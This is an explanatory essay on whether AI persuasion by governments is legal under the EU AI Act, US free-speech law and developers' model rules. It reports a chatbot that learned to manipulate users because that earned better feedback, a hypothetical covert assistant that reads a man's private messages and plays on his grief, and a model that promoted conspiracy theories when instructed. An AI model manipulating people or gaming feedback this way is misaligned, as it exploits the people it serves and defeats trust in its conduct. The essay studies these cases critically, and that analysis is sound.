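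The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work below awareness, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or personal vulnerabilities, and they can count even if the person notices them but can't resist. No human has to intend the system to use these techniques. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because it earns them better feedback. The chatbot in Williams's experiment did this when it talked users out of travelling.

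**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must substantially change people's behaviour or be intended to. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but if a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they may consider that person's reaction instead.

**Impaired decision.** The AI must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The guidelines include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. They also cite a consumer law judgment under which accurate information can mislead if presented in a distorting way. An AI that told residents about street fights but never about lost jobs could therefore meet this condition without making a false statement.

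The ban applies only if the resulting behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others. The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm but not proof of an impaired decision, since such people may be less able to protect themselves. An unpopular opinion is not a listed vulnerability, and under the guidelines ordinary loneliness and grievances don't count either. The Act names ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people in a specific social situation. Clara, a Quaker who gave up her pacifism to work in a weapons factory,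 might therefore be protected as a member of a religious minority, but her pacifism alone probably wouldn't qualify her.

Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent to fine its own public authorities. A town government could therefore run a banned system without being fined, although regulators could still act against the system.

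### A labelled chatbot and a covert one

Suppose the town builds a chatbot that introduces itself as the council's AI and says it wants the bars to close at ten. It makes only accurate claims and explains the case for B to anyone who asks. A neighbouring town gives its residents a general assistant for recipes and paperwork, and secretly instructs it to win support for the same policy. This assistant reads a man's messages, learns that his brother was badly hurt outside a bar, and keeps hinting that his son will be next.

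| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Labelled chatbot | Covert assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | No | Yes |
| Distorts behaviour | No, though it may change many votes | Yes, if it changes votes |
| Impairs an informed decision | Probably not | Probably |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Depends on what people then do |

The labelled chatbot is close to the European Commission's description of lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. This is true however many people it converts. The covert assistant uses a prohibited technique and probably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, but whether this article bans it depends on the town's voting rules. If 70 of 100 residents already support closing the bars and a simple majority is enough, bar staff will lose their jobs whether or not the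 man is converted. If the town needs 80 votes, ten secret conversions would close the bars, and the lost wages might count as significant financial harm.

The covert assistant does worse on Shaheed's questions because the man didn't consent to the influence and couldn't reasonably have noticed it, and because the town used its power over him to promote one view. Under the broader account of manipulation, it wouldn't matter whether anyone lost a job.

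The ban would cover many more cases if conversion itself counted as a significant harm, and there is some case for counting it. The guidelines say that lasting or irreversible effects are usually significant, and a person who has lost the convictions she lived by may never get them back. The guidelines also tell regulators to consider effects on large groups.

But this reading doesn't fit the article very well, because the impaired decision and the harm are separate conditions. If an impaired decision were always a harm, the harm condition would add nothing. The guidelines also describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and say the ban doesn't cover it because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. The chatbot changes what people want by bypassing their awareness, and the Commission apparently sees no significant harm in the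 change itself.

A change of opinion about closing time almost certainly isn't a significant harm. Clara's case is more arguable, because someone who loses her friends and her faith may suffer psychologically. But she says she is happy at the factory, which makes the harm hard to prove. The Act lets other people with grounds complain to a regulator, so her daughters could complain for her.

European data protection law may be more useful against the covert assistant. It treats political opinions and religious beliefs as sensitive, so a public body needs a specific legal ground to process information about them. The neighbouring town would have trouble finding one for reading private messages to identify opponents of its policy.

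### The counsellor's right to speak

American law treats this kind of conversation as a matter of the speaker's rights. Conversion therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Shaheed considers it ineffective and harmful, and reports the view that it can violate the freedom of thought of people who undergo it. Colorado banned licensed therapists from practising it on minors. Kaley Chiles, a Christian counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued the state, arguing that the ban restricted her speech.

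On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The lower courts had upheld Colorado's conversion therapy ban as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. The Supreme Court held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulates speech by viewpoint. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution bars attempts to "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech", as Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports. Justice Elena Kagan, one of the Court's liberals, agreed in a concurrence that the law conflicted with free speech "because it regulates speech based on viewpoint", according to Reason's *Why SCOTUS Ruled 8–1 Against Colorado's 'Conversion Therapy' Ban* (2026).

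Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, as Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws survive this test. The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. *SCOTUS rules Colorado’s ban on conversion therapy for minors probably violates First* (Gay City News) reports that the Court held that the trial judge should have blocked enforcement against Chiles while her lawsuit continued. Mauler and Osorio, who welcome the decision, also note in *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that the majority called the question before it "a narrow one".

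The ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* will still affect other states. *This is Not Medical Advice* (2026), from CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, predicts challenges to similar laws across the country. It contrasts the ruling with *United States v. Skrmetti*, in which the same Court let Tennessee ban gender-affirming medical care for minors. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter in *Chiles*, warned that the decision could weaken states' power to regulate medical care. Bard's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a law professor's critique, argues that the decision will hurt LGBTQ young people most.

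After *Chiles*, an American state would struggle to defend a law that forbids private chatbots from arguing people out of a particular belief but lets them argue for it. A law that bans deceptive techniques regardless of viewpoint would have a better chance. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it is, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

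Existing state laws on AI manipulation are narrow. Texas has a section on "manipulation of human behavior" in a law that took effect in January 2026, but it covers only AI intended to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence how they vote. This ban could apply to a bot that posed as a neighbour to campaign for an early closing time, but it wouldn't apply to one that disclosed it was an AI.

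*Chiles* also protects private speakers from the government, and a town government is not a private speaker. American courts let governments promote their own policies, but a state legislature can usually tell its towns what they may do. A state could therefore ban its towns from running conversion campaigns much more easily than it could ban companies from doing so.

### What developers tell their models

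Most governments would rent a model from a company, so the company's rules could matter more than the law. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. It requires Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses, and if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. It should also remember that it talks to a great many people, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

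The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts or emphasising some views over others. They also forbid political content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group on behalf of a government or campaign, but allow persuasive political content for a general audience.

Both sets of rules would forbid the covert assistant. The labelled chatbot is a harder case because the agenda is the town's, not the model's. Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one. A chatbot that openly argues the council's case with accurate claims seems to be allowed, unless it tailors its arguments to each listener's weak points. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a government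 might ask for a specialised one.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, so they need testing. In 2025, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues introduced HumanAgencyBench, which measures six ways in which assistants support or undermine people's control over their own lives. Anthropic's models did best overall, but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. That test predates the new constitution, but Costello's last experiment came after it, and Claude Opus 4.6 still promoted conspiracy theories when the researchers instructed it to, as a town might secretly instruct its chatbot.

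Developers also disagree about how closely to watch for manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks before releasing a model, and said it would rely on its behaviour rules and usage policies instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. A capability test would measure how well a model could manipulate people, but it wouldn't show how a government's version was being used. An auditor could learn that only from the version's instructions and a sample of its conversations.

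### Polite, truthful and every week

Now suppose the labelled chatbot rings each of the 30 residents once a week instead of waiting for them to open it. It identifies itself and makes an accurate case for closing the bars at ten. Anyone can hang up, and nobody's permit depends on staying on the line. Each new call brings a better argument, and the calls continue until the resident agrees.

The AI Act probably doesn't forbid using the chatbot to change people's minds about closing time, because the chatbot uses no banned technique and such a change is not a significant harm. American free speech law lets governments argue for their policies. The developers' rules permit accurate and relevant arguments but barely address how many the chatbot may make to one person.

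The *Larissis* judgment is the best authority against the calls. The officers spoke to Kokkalis about 80 times during his time in the unit, or about once a week, and they were polite too. But the Court relied on their rank. If the chatbot has no power over residents, the town's lawyers will compare them to Zounara, who was free to leave. The residents' lawyers can answer that she was dealing with two officers from a small church, and that it is harder to feel free of the body that sets your taxes and allocates your children's school places. No court seems to have decided which comparison is right.

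Shaheed's question about consent would help the residents more, since none of them asked for the calls. In Europe they could also object to the town's use of their personal data, and the town would have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds to continue. But each resident would have to know about this right and use it before the calls succeed, because a convert is unlikely to object.

A simpler rule would forbid a government's AI from contacting people about a contested policy unless they had asked it to, and require it to stop when told. The AI would then leave alone the retired postman who likes to meet his friends at eleven. It could still persuade a neighbour who rang it out of curiosity that the bars should close.
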